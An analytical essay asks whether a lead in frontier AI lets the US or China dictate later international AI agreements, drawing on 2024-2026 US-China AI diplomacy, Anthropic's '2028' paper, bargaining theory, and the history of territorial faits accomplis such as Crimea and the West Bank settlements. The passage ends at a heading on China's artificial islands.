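# Can a Lead in Frontier AI Settle the Terms of Later International Agreements?

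## What would it mean for an AI lead to settle the terms of a later agreement?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, whether or not its developers have released it. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a long task, while older systems did one job, such as playing chess. Only a few companies build models at this level, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and almost no binding international rules limit what they may build. Governments may one day negotiate such rules. If one side is well ahead by then, it might be able to decide what the rules contain, or to do without them.

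A capability lead is the distance between one party's best AI and a rival's. Analysts usually measure it in months. If a Chinese model released in December can do what the best American model could do the previous April, the American lead is eight months. The party may be a company or a state, but companies build the models and only governments sign treaties. An "American lead" is in practice the lead of a few American firms, which the US government can protect or restrain by law but does not own.

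Developers train stronger models without asking foreign governments for permission. Each stronger model is a unilateral gain, an advance that one party makes without the others' consent and outside any agreement. Scholars of international conflict use a narrower term, fait accompli, for a limited gain that a state takes without consent, hoping the other side will accept it rather than escalate. The standard case is a seizure of territory, such as when troops occupy a disputed island overnight and the neighbouring state has to choose between accepting the new border and fighting over it.

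Most progress in AI doesn't fit that pattern well, because a better model in California doesn't take any decision away from the Chinese government. Some steps fit it better. Suppose two governments were discussing whether anyone should publish the weights of very capable models, the files of numbers that let people run a model on their own machines. If a developer published such weights during the talks, the negotiators would have little left to decide, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

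### Three claims about what a lead can do

The claim that the leader will "settle the terms" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

A bargaining advantage means only that the leader gets better terms than it otherwise would. Negotiators weigh any offer against what they would have if the talks failed, and a country with stronger AI may have less to fear from failure. Suppose two states are discussing inspections of each other's data centres. The one ahead can more easily walk away, so it insists on inspectors who count chips and never look at the models, and it gets its way. The other state still has a say, because it accepts this treaty as better than no treaty but would have refused a worse one.

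A treaty-protected advantage is one that the agreement itself records and keeps others from matching. Its extent depends largely on the baseline, the date or level from which an agreement measures what each party may keep or build. Drafters can also use grandfathering, which exempts those who already hold something from a rule that forbids others to acquire it. For example, a treaty might ban new models that can break into computer systems on their own, but let states keep any such models they had on the day of signature. By contrast, a cap for everyone at the leader's current level would let the follower lawfully reach that level and close the gap.

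A permanent advantage is one that nobody can undo, with or without an agreement. For example, a country's AI might improve its own successors so quickly that the country's lead grows every month, and the country could use its strength to stop rivals from ever building comparable data centres. It might still sign a treaty, but the treaty would change little.

Each claim also needs different evidence. A six-month lead could win concessions if the decisive talks took place during that time, even if the rival caught up a year later. A treaty can protect the lead only if the rival signs it and stays in it, and the rival may regret doing so as it grows stronger. Permanence requires that no rival ever recovers, and a good bargain in one year is not evidence that none will.

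### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

By then the two countries had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a way to contact each other about incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted any limit on the models it may develop.

US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024. It was more an introduction than a negotiation, and *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published by Geopolitechs, found no substantive agreement in what the two sides published afterwards. When President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

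Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more detail. In the only AI item on the Chinese list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the governments establish a China-U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses nearly the same wording but replaces AI with "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term.

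Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

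Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua mentioned no understanding about military decisions, but the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced one on television the next day. He said neither country should start a major military operation unless a person takes part in the decision, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

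The public evidence for this understanding is Bessent's account. VOA pointed out that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The idea has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz recalled in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent described a much wider class of operations but did not explain how much human involvement would be enough, for example whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

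None of this limits the development of AI. The two governments have not agreed on a cap on computing power or a level of capability at which developers must stop. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their technological lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

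Trump said after the meeting that both he and Xi want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also declared that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told AFP shortly before the summit that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In the same interview, published in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks at all.

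No further round of AI talks had become public by 5 December. The two presidents expected to meet again that month at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two sides have not begun to bargain over limits on development, so each can still hope to improve its position before they do.

### The case for getting ahead before negotiating

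The clearest public argument for using a lead this way comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could stand in 2028 and urges American policymakers to bring about the one in which the United States is far ahead.

The reasoning starts from compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have the talent but lack chips. It cites an analysis of company plans that projects that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In Anthropic's view, Chinese labs have still stayed within months of the frontier by smuggling chips, using data centres in other countries and distilling other models, which means training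 a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities.

Anthropic believes that if Washington closed those routes, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company expects such a lead to reinforce itself, because more compute lets a lab run more experiments, the experiments yield better methods, and the resulting models do a growing share of the research on their successors.

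Anthropic holds that whichever political system produces the strongest models will shape the rules and norms for AI. In its favourable scenario, American labs release models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set those rules. Anthropic also calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democratic states to get favourable terms from authoritarian ones, and expects it to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

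Anthropic also warns that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It concludes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

This is mostly a claim about bargaining advantage. The phrase "lock in" sounds stronger, but the paper does not describe an advantage protected by treaty. The lead would be locked in by export controls and measures against distillation, which the United States and its allies would impose without China's signature. Anthropic also doesn't explicitly claim that the lead would be permanent. It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects an ongoing contest. But it also describes a lead that compounds and a "self-reinforcing cycle", which suggests permanence, and a reader could easily take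 the paper to promise more than a gap of one or two years.

Much of the rule-setting that Anthropic has in mind would happen without a treaty, through the spread of American models and the habits of the countries that buy them. A country in second place can also set rules this way. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are slightly weaker but cheap, and Beijing gains influence over the markets that adopt them. Anthropic accepts that wide adoption could outweigh a deficit in model quality, so a lead of months does not automatically bring influence over rules.

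The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a large lead helps make talks productive. Anthropic cites no negotiation in which a wide gap helped, and neither scenario covers the case in which the United States is far ahead and Beijing responds by refusing to negotiate. Anthropic also shows no calculation for the figure of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic has a clear interest in the outcome. It sells frontier models and competes with the labs whose chip supply it wants to cut, and it asks for legislation to make clear that distillation attacks on American models are illegal. Its estimate of what tighter controls would achieve could still be right, but it deserves an independent check.

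Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shifted the emphasis toward cooperation. In an essay of 12 September, he called for a slowdown in AI development and wrote that pacing it globally "will require cooperation with China", as AP reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He still wanted the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to continue. In this view, the United States should keep its lead, but the lead cannot achieve the main goal of a global slowdown unless Beijing agrees to slow down too.

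### A rival that expects to catch up

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. A government that expects to catch up in a year or two has little reason to accept terms that reflect its weakness today. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship allows, though he thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks.

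McGuire and Anthropic agree that a narrow gap makes talks harder. Anthropic proposes widening the gap, which works only if Beijing comes to believe it cannot catch up and then prefers negotiating to redoubling its efforts.

Beijing has publicly rejected the premise that whoever leads in AI should write the rules. The day after Trump remarked that "whoever wins AI, wins", the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that on 15 September he called for all countries to build a governance framework on broad consensus, with the United Nations as the main channel, and said that no single country or enterprise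 can develop effective solutions on its own. China's Commerce Ministry had by then accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

These are public statements and do not show what China would sign. China's preference for the United Nations probably suits a country that is behind, since a technical lead counts for less among nearly two hundred governments than between two. China has also dealt with the United States directly, as the dialogue and the incident channel show, but nothing in those arrangements is based on the American lead.

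## How does acting first change the terms a rival will accept?

### The no-deal outcome

A party's no-deal outcome, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is what it gets if negotiations fail. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the benefits of a deal, and economists still often start from it. Under this rule, when the parties are dividing something like money and neither is the better bargainer, each gets its no-deal value plus half of the value the deal adds.

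Suppose two states can share benefits worth 100 if they agree, and each gets 20 if they don't. The deal adds 60, which they split equally, so each ends up with 50. Now suppose one state builds better AI and could get 40 without a deal. The deal then adds only 40, because the two states would have 60 between them without it. They again split the gain equally, so the leader ends up with 60 (40 plus 20) and its rival with 40 (20 plus 20).

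The leader would do just as well by worsening its rival's position, for example by cutting off the rival's supply of chips, as by improving its own.

| Situation | No-deal values (leader, rival) | What the deal adds | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is ahead | 20, 20 | 60 | 50, 50 |
| The leader improves its own position | 40, 20 | 40 | 60, 40 |
| The leader worsens its rival's position | 20, 0 | 80 | 60, 40 |
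| The rival catches up | 40, 40 | 20 | 50, 50 |

Under Nash's rule, the split depends only on the difference between the two no-deal values, and the leader gets half of that difference on top of an even share. The difference must exist when the parties sign. The split returns to 50 each if the rival catches up during the talks, or if the leader's advantage becomes obsolete and its no-deal value falls back to 20.

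A capability lead helps in negotiations only if it makes failed talks less harmful to the leader or more harmful to the rival, and it may do neither. A government that worries about an AI accident in either country does badly if the talks fail, even when its own labs are ahead. If the United States wanted the global slowdown that Amodei wants, it would also do badly without an agreement, because it cannot bring about that slowdown alone.

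### Investing before the talks

If a better no-deal outcome brings better terms, both states have a reason to improve theirs before negotiating. Suppose a state must give up 8 to raise its no-deal value from 20 to 40. A state that does this alone gains 10 in the deal and comes out 2 ahead. If both do it, they split the benefits evenly as before, and each ends up 8 worse off. Neither wants to hold back, because a state that does so while the other acts gets 40 instead of 42.

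Economists have studied this problem closely in climate policy. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that negotiate only in the second of two periods. In the first period, each region sets its own policy, such as how much polluting equipment to replace, which determines how much it will cost that region to cut emissions later. In the second period, the regions agree on emissions and on a payment from one to the other. They divide the gains from the agreement using a version of the Nash bargaining solution in which one region may take more than half.

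A state's share of what the deal adds determines whether it gains more by raising its own no-deal value or by lowering its rival's. In the example above, suppose a state could take 80 per cent. Raising its own no-deal value by 20 would gain it only 4, because the deal would then add less. Lowering its rival's by 20 would gain it 16. For a state that takes only 20 per cent, raising its own value would gain it 16 and lowering its rival's would gain it 4.

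Beccherle and Tirole found two reasons for a region to buy less clean equipment before climate talks. First, a region that keeps its dirty equipment will pollute heavily if the talks fail. This would harm the other region, which is therefore more willing to pay for a deal. They call this the brinkmanship effect, and it is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power. Second, a region with little bargaining power gets hardly more from a deal than it would without one, so it plans mainly for failure. Because it would pollute more without a treaty than under one, it has less use for clean equipment.

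A region has a further motive to commit itself to high emissions if each extra tonne does more damage than the last. Its commitment makes the other region's own pollution more harmful to that other region, which would then cut back even without a treaty.

All these motives lead the regions to invest too little in clean technology before the talks, and emissions stay too high even after an agreement. In one of the paper's examples, each region replaces dirty equipment only until the last replacement costs as much as the damage it prevents in that region, which is half the damage it prevents in both if the regions are identical. The regions would have invested the same amount if no talks had been coming. In other cases, the delayed agreement leaves more pollution than no negotiation at all.

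Bård Harstad's *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2008) reaches a similar result with a model that runs over many periods. Countries in the model invest less when they anticipate future negotiations, so a series of short agreements on emissions makes everyone worse off. One reason they invest less is that a country that lowers its own cost of cutting emissions can expect the others to ask it for deeper cuts next time. Long agreements induce more investment. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) also uses a game of this kind to compare short and long agreements.

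The same reasoning probably predicts too much investment in AI. Clean technology benefits every country, so each builds too little of it. A larger data centre for training AI mostly benefits its owner if the talks fail, and it may also worsen the rival's position. States that expect to bargain over limits on AI would therefore build more computing capacity beforehand than they would otherwise want. They would also neglect work that is useful mainly under a treaty, such as methods for inspecting each other's data centres.

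The climate models cannot show how large this effect is. AI companies invest because they expect profits, and most of them would probably build the same data centres even if nobody had proposed a treaty. The effect is more likely to appear in government actions such as export controls, subsidies and military projects.

Beccherle and Tirole also argued that a region that expects to negotiate later has a reason to sell permits for future emissions in advance, because this commits it to higher emissions if the talks fail. They recommended that countries that cannot yet agree on an ambitious climate treaty at least agree to limit such sales.

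### Going ahead without the rival

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber described another way states can worsen a rival's no-deal outcome. States have what he called go-it-alone power if they can set up an arrangement among themselves and benefit from it without the others. Once they do, an excluded state can no longer keep things as they were. It has to choose between joining and staying outside, and it may dislike both.

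Suppose a country values the present situation at 20. Its neighbours form a club, which leaves the country with 5 outside the club or 12 inside it. The country joins voluntarily, but it is worse off than before the club existed. One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. In his account, Mexico sought a trade agreement because it feared losing trade and investment to Canada after the United States and Canada signed their own agreement in 1988, though Mexico's leaders would have preferred that neither agreement existed.

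Gruber's argument weakens a common defence of treaties, that states join them freely and so must gain from them. Rosecrance reviewed the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* He welcomed its insight into why states join institutions even when they might be expected to resist a stronger power, but disagreed with Gruber's explanation of why balancing, in which weaker states combine against a stronger one, has declined and why international institutions have multiplied.

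In AI, the United States and its allies might agree on safety rules and sell advanced chips and models only to countries that accept them. This would put pressure on countries with no other supplier, but much less on China, which makes its own models and some of its own chips. Cheap Chinese models would also give other countries an alternative. Go-it-alone power depends on how much a country loses by being excluded, and a lead of a few months may not make that loss large enough to get a rival to accept the terms.

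Power also matters when every state gains from an agreement. There are usually many possible agreements in which no state could do better without another doing worse. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states negotiating over communications mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that their relative power decided the outcome. He thought other scholars had paid too much attention to information and monitoring, because designing an agreement well does not resolve a conflict over who gets what.

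His cases differ in how evenly states shared power. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), power was very uneven and states disagreed about basic principles. No international regime developed, and the stronger states did what they pleased. Power was more even in telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, where states needed each other's cooperation, and they created common rules. Until the 1970s they had little conflict over frequencies, because they mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone. Once the choice of rules favoured some states over others, disputes intensified, and relative bargaining power largely determined how they ended.

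This supports the view that a leader can get better terms, but counts against the idea that those terms last. New technologies changed which states had power, and the states then changed the rules. Krasner found that earlier institutional choices had not constrained the states much.

Acting first can also settle which agreement the states choose. Suppose two governments both want a common format for reporting AI incidents, but each prefers its own. If one has already built its system and required its companies to use it, the other may do better to adopt that format than to insist on its own. The first government gets its way because everyone can see that it won't switch. If it could switch easily, the other government could wait for it to switch.

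### A rival that can wait

A rival that dislikes the terms on offer can also hold out for better ones. The political scientist James Fearon studied when states do this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He showed that when states care more about the future, a deal is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. Enforcement is easier because each state has more to lose if the other retaliates against cheating, which is why many scholars had argued that caring about the future helps states cooperate.

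In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and then decide continuously whether to honour it. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. While they bargain, each holds out and bears the cost of having no deal until one gives in. If they don't settle immediately, the expected delay is

expected delay = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

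where x − y is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, r is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without a deal.

In Fearon's example, the difference between the deals is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount by only 5 per cent, the expected delay doubles to two years, and the chance of settling within a year falls to about 39 per cent.

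A state has more reason to hold out for better terms the longer it expects to benefit from them, because the terms are worth more while the loss from each year without a deal stays the same. States therefore bargain harder, and take longer to settle, over a deal that will bind them for decades than over one that will soon expire.

Fearon also considered two states that hold out without knowing how much the other loses by waiting. A state that loses less holds out longer and tends to get its preferred deal. If the discount rate is 10 per cent and the better deal is worth 1 a year, a state that loses 1.5 a year without a deal would hold out for about 4 years, while one that loses only 1.1 would hold out for about 17. The exact figures depend on Fearon's assumptions, but they show that a state with a better no-deal outcome can gain from holding out much longer.

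An important restriction of the model, which Fearon discussed, is that the states can choose only between two deals and cannot compromise. If they could propose any compromise and knew everything about each other, standard theory predicts that they would agree at once. If they could compromise but kept some things private, some versions of the theory predict long delays and others almost none. How much real governments discount the future is also hard to measure, so Fearon could offer only broad comparisons as evidence.

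Some of his cases fit well. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1967, governments made the decisive concessions just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the 1950s, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, preferred to continue an expensive arms race because he expected the Soviet economy to give way first. He wrote in 1955 that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Here the leader held out, which shows that a lead can delay an agreement as well as improve its terms.

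Fearon did not model a rival that catches up, but the earlier example can be extended to include one. Suppose the 60 to 40 split is now a yearly flow of benefits, and the rival expects to draw level in two years. It can sign today and receive 40 a year, or it can wait, receiving 20 a year for two years and then 50 a year once it is level. Ignoring discounting, the rival does better to sign today if the treaty's benefits end within six years from now, and to wait if they last longer.

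The leader can avoid the delay by asking for less. If the benefits run for ten years and the leader also expects its lead to end in two, waiting is worth an average of 48 a year to the leader and 44 to the rival. Under Nash's rule, they would sign now and split the benefits 52 to 48. The leader gains 2 points a year over an even split instead of 10, because its two-year advantage is spread over ten years.

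The two sides may disagree about how long the lead will last. If the leader is sure that it will still be able to get 60 in two years, waiting is worth 56 a year to it, while the rival still values waiting at 44. Together they expect 100 from waiting, so signing today offers them nothing extra. If the treaty's benefits ran for longer than ten years, both sides would prefer to wait, each expecting better terms later. Chris McGuire has remarked that China believes it can catch up. Such a belief makes agreement harder, especially if the leader is equally sure of its lead.

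A very one-sided treaty is also harder to keep. In Fearon's model, a state with poor terms is more tempted to break the agreement, though it will put up with worse terms if it would suffer badly without a deal. A rival that signed an unequal treaty while it was behind may therefore break it as it catches up, because it then has less to fear from the treaty's collapse.

### Gains that make the next gain easier

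So far the lead has stayed the same or faded, but it can also grow when the leader uses it, if each gain strengthens the leader's position in the next negotiation. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analysed this problem with two states that divide territory over many rounds. Land is valuable in itself, but it also helps a state win wars, so any land a state concedes makes it weaker in later rounds.

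Let x be the share of territory that state 1 holds, from 0 to 1, and let p(x) be its chance of winning a war when it holds that share. In each round, state 1 presents state 2 with a new division as a fait accompli. State 2 can accept it or go to war. If state 2 fights at once, the old division determines the odds, because state 1 has not yet had time to turn the new land into military strength. If state 2 accepts, state 1 enters the next round with better odds. A war harms both states and eliminates the loser.

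State 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, so it asks for the most that state 2 would give up rather than fight, and state 2 accepts. War never happens in this model if the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, neither state seeks risk, and p(x) changes smoothly. This leaves open whether state 1 ever stops making demands.

They stop at a share x∗ that satisfies

p(x∗) = 1 − u₂(1 − x∗) − c₂(1 − δ)

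Here u₂(1 − x∗) is the value that state 2 gets in each round from its remaining land, and c₂ is its cost of fighting. The discount factor δ measures how much the states value the next round compared with the present one, so c₂(1 − δ) is that cost spread over all future rounds. At x∗, state 2 is indifferent between keeping its remaining land forever and going to war.

Suppose state 2 is risk-neutral, meaning it values land in proportion to the amount, and let c₂(1 − δ) be 0.1. The condition becomes p(x∗) = x∗ − 0.1. State 1 can then hold a share ten percentage points larger than its chance of winning, because state 2 wants to avoid the cost of a war.

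The result depends on how much extra strength comes with extra land. First suppose that state 1's chance of winning is p = 0.25 + 0.5x over the middle range of x, its share of the territory, so that ten more points of territory add five points to its chance of winning. The starting point hardly matters in the long run, because the territory moves towards a stable division in which state 1 holds 70 per cent and has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If δ is 0.9 and the states start with equal shares, state 1 takes less than 2 per cent of the territory in the first round and holds about 62 per cent after ten. Its gains shrink as it approaches 70 per cent. If it started with 80 per cent, state 2 would be willing to fight because its own share was so small, and state 1 would have to give some land back.

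Now let p = 2x − 0.5 over the middle range, so that ten more points of territory add twenty points to the chance of winning. The condition holds at 0.4, but this division is unstable, so a small difference at the start determines which state ends up with nearly everything. If state 1 starts with 41 per cent, each gain makes the next one larger, and it eventually takes everything. Starting from an even division, it holds about 95 per cent after 25 rounds. If it starts with 39 per cent, it must give up land each round until it has only about a tenth left.

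State 2 can see this coming and resists more as a result, but its resistance only slows the process. Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and both start with half. If land had no effect on military strength, state 1 could demand 60 per cent at once and would then stop. Because land does affect strength, state 2 will give up only 1 per cent per round. But it is never worth fighting a war over 1 per cent, so after about 50 rounds state 2 has nothing left. Strategists call this approach salami tactics.

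Fearon showed that other bargaining procedures produce much the same pattern as one in which a single state makes all the demands, provided that each state can always choose to fight and the division keeps moving in one direction. When extra land adds little strength, peaceful bargaining leads toward a rough balance unless the starting division is extreme. When it adds a lot of strength and the starting division is clearly unequal, the weaker state loses nearly everything. If the states start out roughly equal, the procedure may decide whether the balance holds.

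The outcome can be much worse when p(x) jumps, so that a tiny concession greatly changes the military odds. Fearon's example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where holding a small area gives a large military advantage. State 1 might be satisfied with a little more land, but it cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage to demand much more. State 2 may then prefer to fight before it concedes anything.

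For example, suppose state 1 holds 30 per cent of the territory and has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, war reduces each state's payoff by 0.1 per round, and δ is still 0.9. State 1 is dissatisfied because fighting is worth 0.4 per round to it and its land is worth only 0.3. If state 1's chance of winning rose smoothly with its territory, state 2 would do better to concede a little land than to fight. But suppose any concession would raise that chance to 60 per cent. State 2 would then get 0.40 per round from fighting now and only 0.34 from conceding, so the states go to war.

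This can happen only when one state's share of the territory is far from matching its military strength. When the two match, neither state wants to fight, and when one state is overwhelmingly strong, the weaker one has too little to gain from fighting.

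## How have seizures of territory shaped later settlements?

In Fearon's model, a state takes land, and its rival must either accept the new division or fight. Governments have taken land this way dozens of times in the past century. Later talks have often started from the new division, but the governments that took land have found it much harder to get a treaty that makes it legally theirs.

### How states have taken land since 1918

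Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has collected cases of territorial seizure. In his 2018 lecture, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, he compared three ways to get a wallet. A robber can shoot the owner and take it (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or grab it and bet that the owner won't attack him to get it back (fait accompli). Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in 1990, Germany got the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia by coercion in 1938, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014.

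Altman classifies attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force and attempts to seize a small part of one as land grabs. He compares the land grabs with cases in which a state gave up land after a public threat. From 1918 to 2016, states took territory through 112 land grabs and only 13 public threats, according to figures from his 2017 article quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Since 1945, there have been 82 such land grabs and 2 such threats. An earlier version of the data, ending in 2015, had 105 land grabs and 12 threats for the whole period, and 75 and 1 after 1945.

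These numbers imply 30 land grabs by fait accompli in the 27 years before 1945 and 82 in the 72 years that followed, or about 1.1 a year in both periods, while the number of states grew greatly. They don't support The National Interest's conclusion that faits accomplis are on the rise. The big change was in threats, which won land 11 times before 1945 and almost never afterwards.

Only 84 of the 112 land grabs were distinct cases, because the total also includes some double counting. In 28 of the 84, the loser immediately tried to retake the land, and Altman counted each attempt as another land grab. In the other 56, or two thirds, the loser made no immediate attempt, though the state that took the land may have lost it later.

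Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). This wider category includes large conquests and failed attempts. Altman finds that large conquests have become rarer while small seizures have continued, and that many wars since 1945 began with a fait accompli that went wrong.

This comparison of seizures with public threats leaves out land that states exchanged in ordinary talks, so it doesn't show that a state does better by seizing land than by negotiating. According to *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey, 2020), China, for example, settled border disputes with Laos, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan between 1993 and 2004, and it conceded at least half of the disputed land in many of its settlements.

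States have also increasingly targeted places with few people and no garrison, where the risk of war is lower, according to Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020). Of the 36 island seizures Altman counted since 1918, 28 were distinct cases, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. A state that seized territory its rival valued more could not expect the same result.

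### Why a state seizes land before it asks

Seizing land is risky, so a state that could get the same land by negotiating would avoid seizing it. In *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), the political scientist Ahmer Tarar models a dissatisfied state that can either bargain over something its rival holds or seize part of it. Tarar gives two reasons why the state might choose seizure.

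A challenger may seize territory rather than negotiate because it is unsure whether the defender would fight. Suppose an island is worth 100 to the challenger, a war over it would leave the challenger 50 worse off, and the defender offers a share worth 25 in talks. The defender says it would fight for the rest, but it would say this even if it were bluffing, so the challenger learns little. If the challenger thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the defender would give way, a seizure is worth 70 to it on average (80 per cent of 100, minus 20 per cent of 50). That is more than the 25 on offer, so the challenger does better to seize the island, even though it sees a one-in-five chance of war.

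The other reason is that demanding the territory first gives the defender time to prepare. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to the challenger, and a surprise landing has an 80 per cent chance of success and brings losses equal to 10. The landing is then worth 70 on average. If the challenger makes a demand first, the defender sends troops and the chance of success falls to 30 per cent. A landing is then worth only 20, so the defender has no reason to offer much more than that.

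Both might prefer a deal that gave the challenger 75 and avoided a crisis. But the challenger would have to trust the defender not to reinforce the island during the talks, and the defender would gain by reinforcing it. Tarar argues, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, that the challenger does not believe the defender will hold back. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage.

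The preparations can be small. Altman recommends tripwires, small forces that an attacker could not remove without risking a much larger war, such as the Western garrison in West Berlin. Japan controls the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, and Altman considers the lack of a tripwire there a serious weakness. But he warns that placing troops on the islands could provoke China and would itself be a fait accompli.

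### How a seizure changes the talks

A seizure of territory shifts the decision whether to start a fight from the challenger to the state that lost the land. Hastey describes this as a shift from deterrence (persuading a rival not to act) to compellence (making it undo what it has done). Compellence is usually harder because the new holder has dug in and the loser would almost certainly have to attack to restore the old line.

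A seizure of territory usually becomes harder to reverse with time. The holder builds roads and bases, and civilians may move in who vote and will resist leaving. Negotiators who want a deal soon tend to start from what each side now holds and discuss changes to that. The holder then expects something in return for any land it gives back, even if it had no right to take it.

Holding disputed land gives a state bargaining power. Taylor Fravel, a specialist in China's border disputes, measures that power by how much of the contested land a state occupies and how well it can project force there. But Fravel also found, as Hastey recounts, that China used force in these disputes only when it thought its position was weakening. In those cases, China moved first to stop its position from getting worse.

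#### The West Bank

Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan in the 1967 war, a much larger conquest than a typical fait accompli. The settlements came later and more gradually. Excluding East Jerusalem, the number of Israelis living in them grew from about 110,000 in 1993, when Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began the Oslo peace process, to roughly 190,000 by 2000.

On 23 December 2000, President Bill Clinton read out his terms for a final agreement to Israeli and Palestinian negotiators. The Palestinian state would receive 94 to 96 per cent of the West Bank. Israel would annex the rest and give up land equal to 1 to 3 per cent of the West Bank in exchange, so the Palestinians would have ended up with land equal to 95 to 99 per cent of it. Clinton wanted the border to leave 80 per cent of the settlers in blocks that Israel would annex, while keeping the annexed area small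 and the Palestinian territory contiguous.

Israel might have obtained some border changes for security reasons even without settlements. But the 80 per cent rule tied the new border to where settlers lived, which earlier building had determined. In the terms used for AI leads, the settlements gave Israel a bargaining advantage. It never became a treaty-protected advantage, because both sides accepted the terms only with reservations and Clinton left office in January 2001 without an agreement.

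Governments can also remove settlements. Israel evacuated its settlements in Sinai under its 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, and it withdrew about 8,000 settlers from Gaza in 2005 without a treaty. The West Bank settlements already had a much larger population in 2000, and that population has more than doubled since.

#### China's artificial islands

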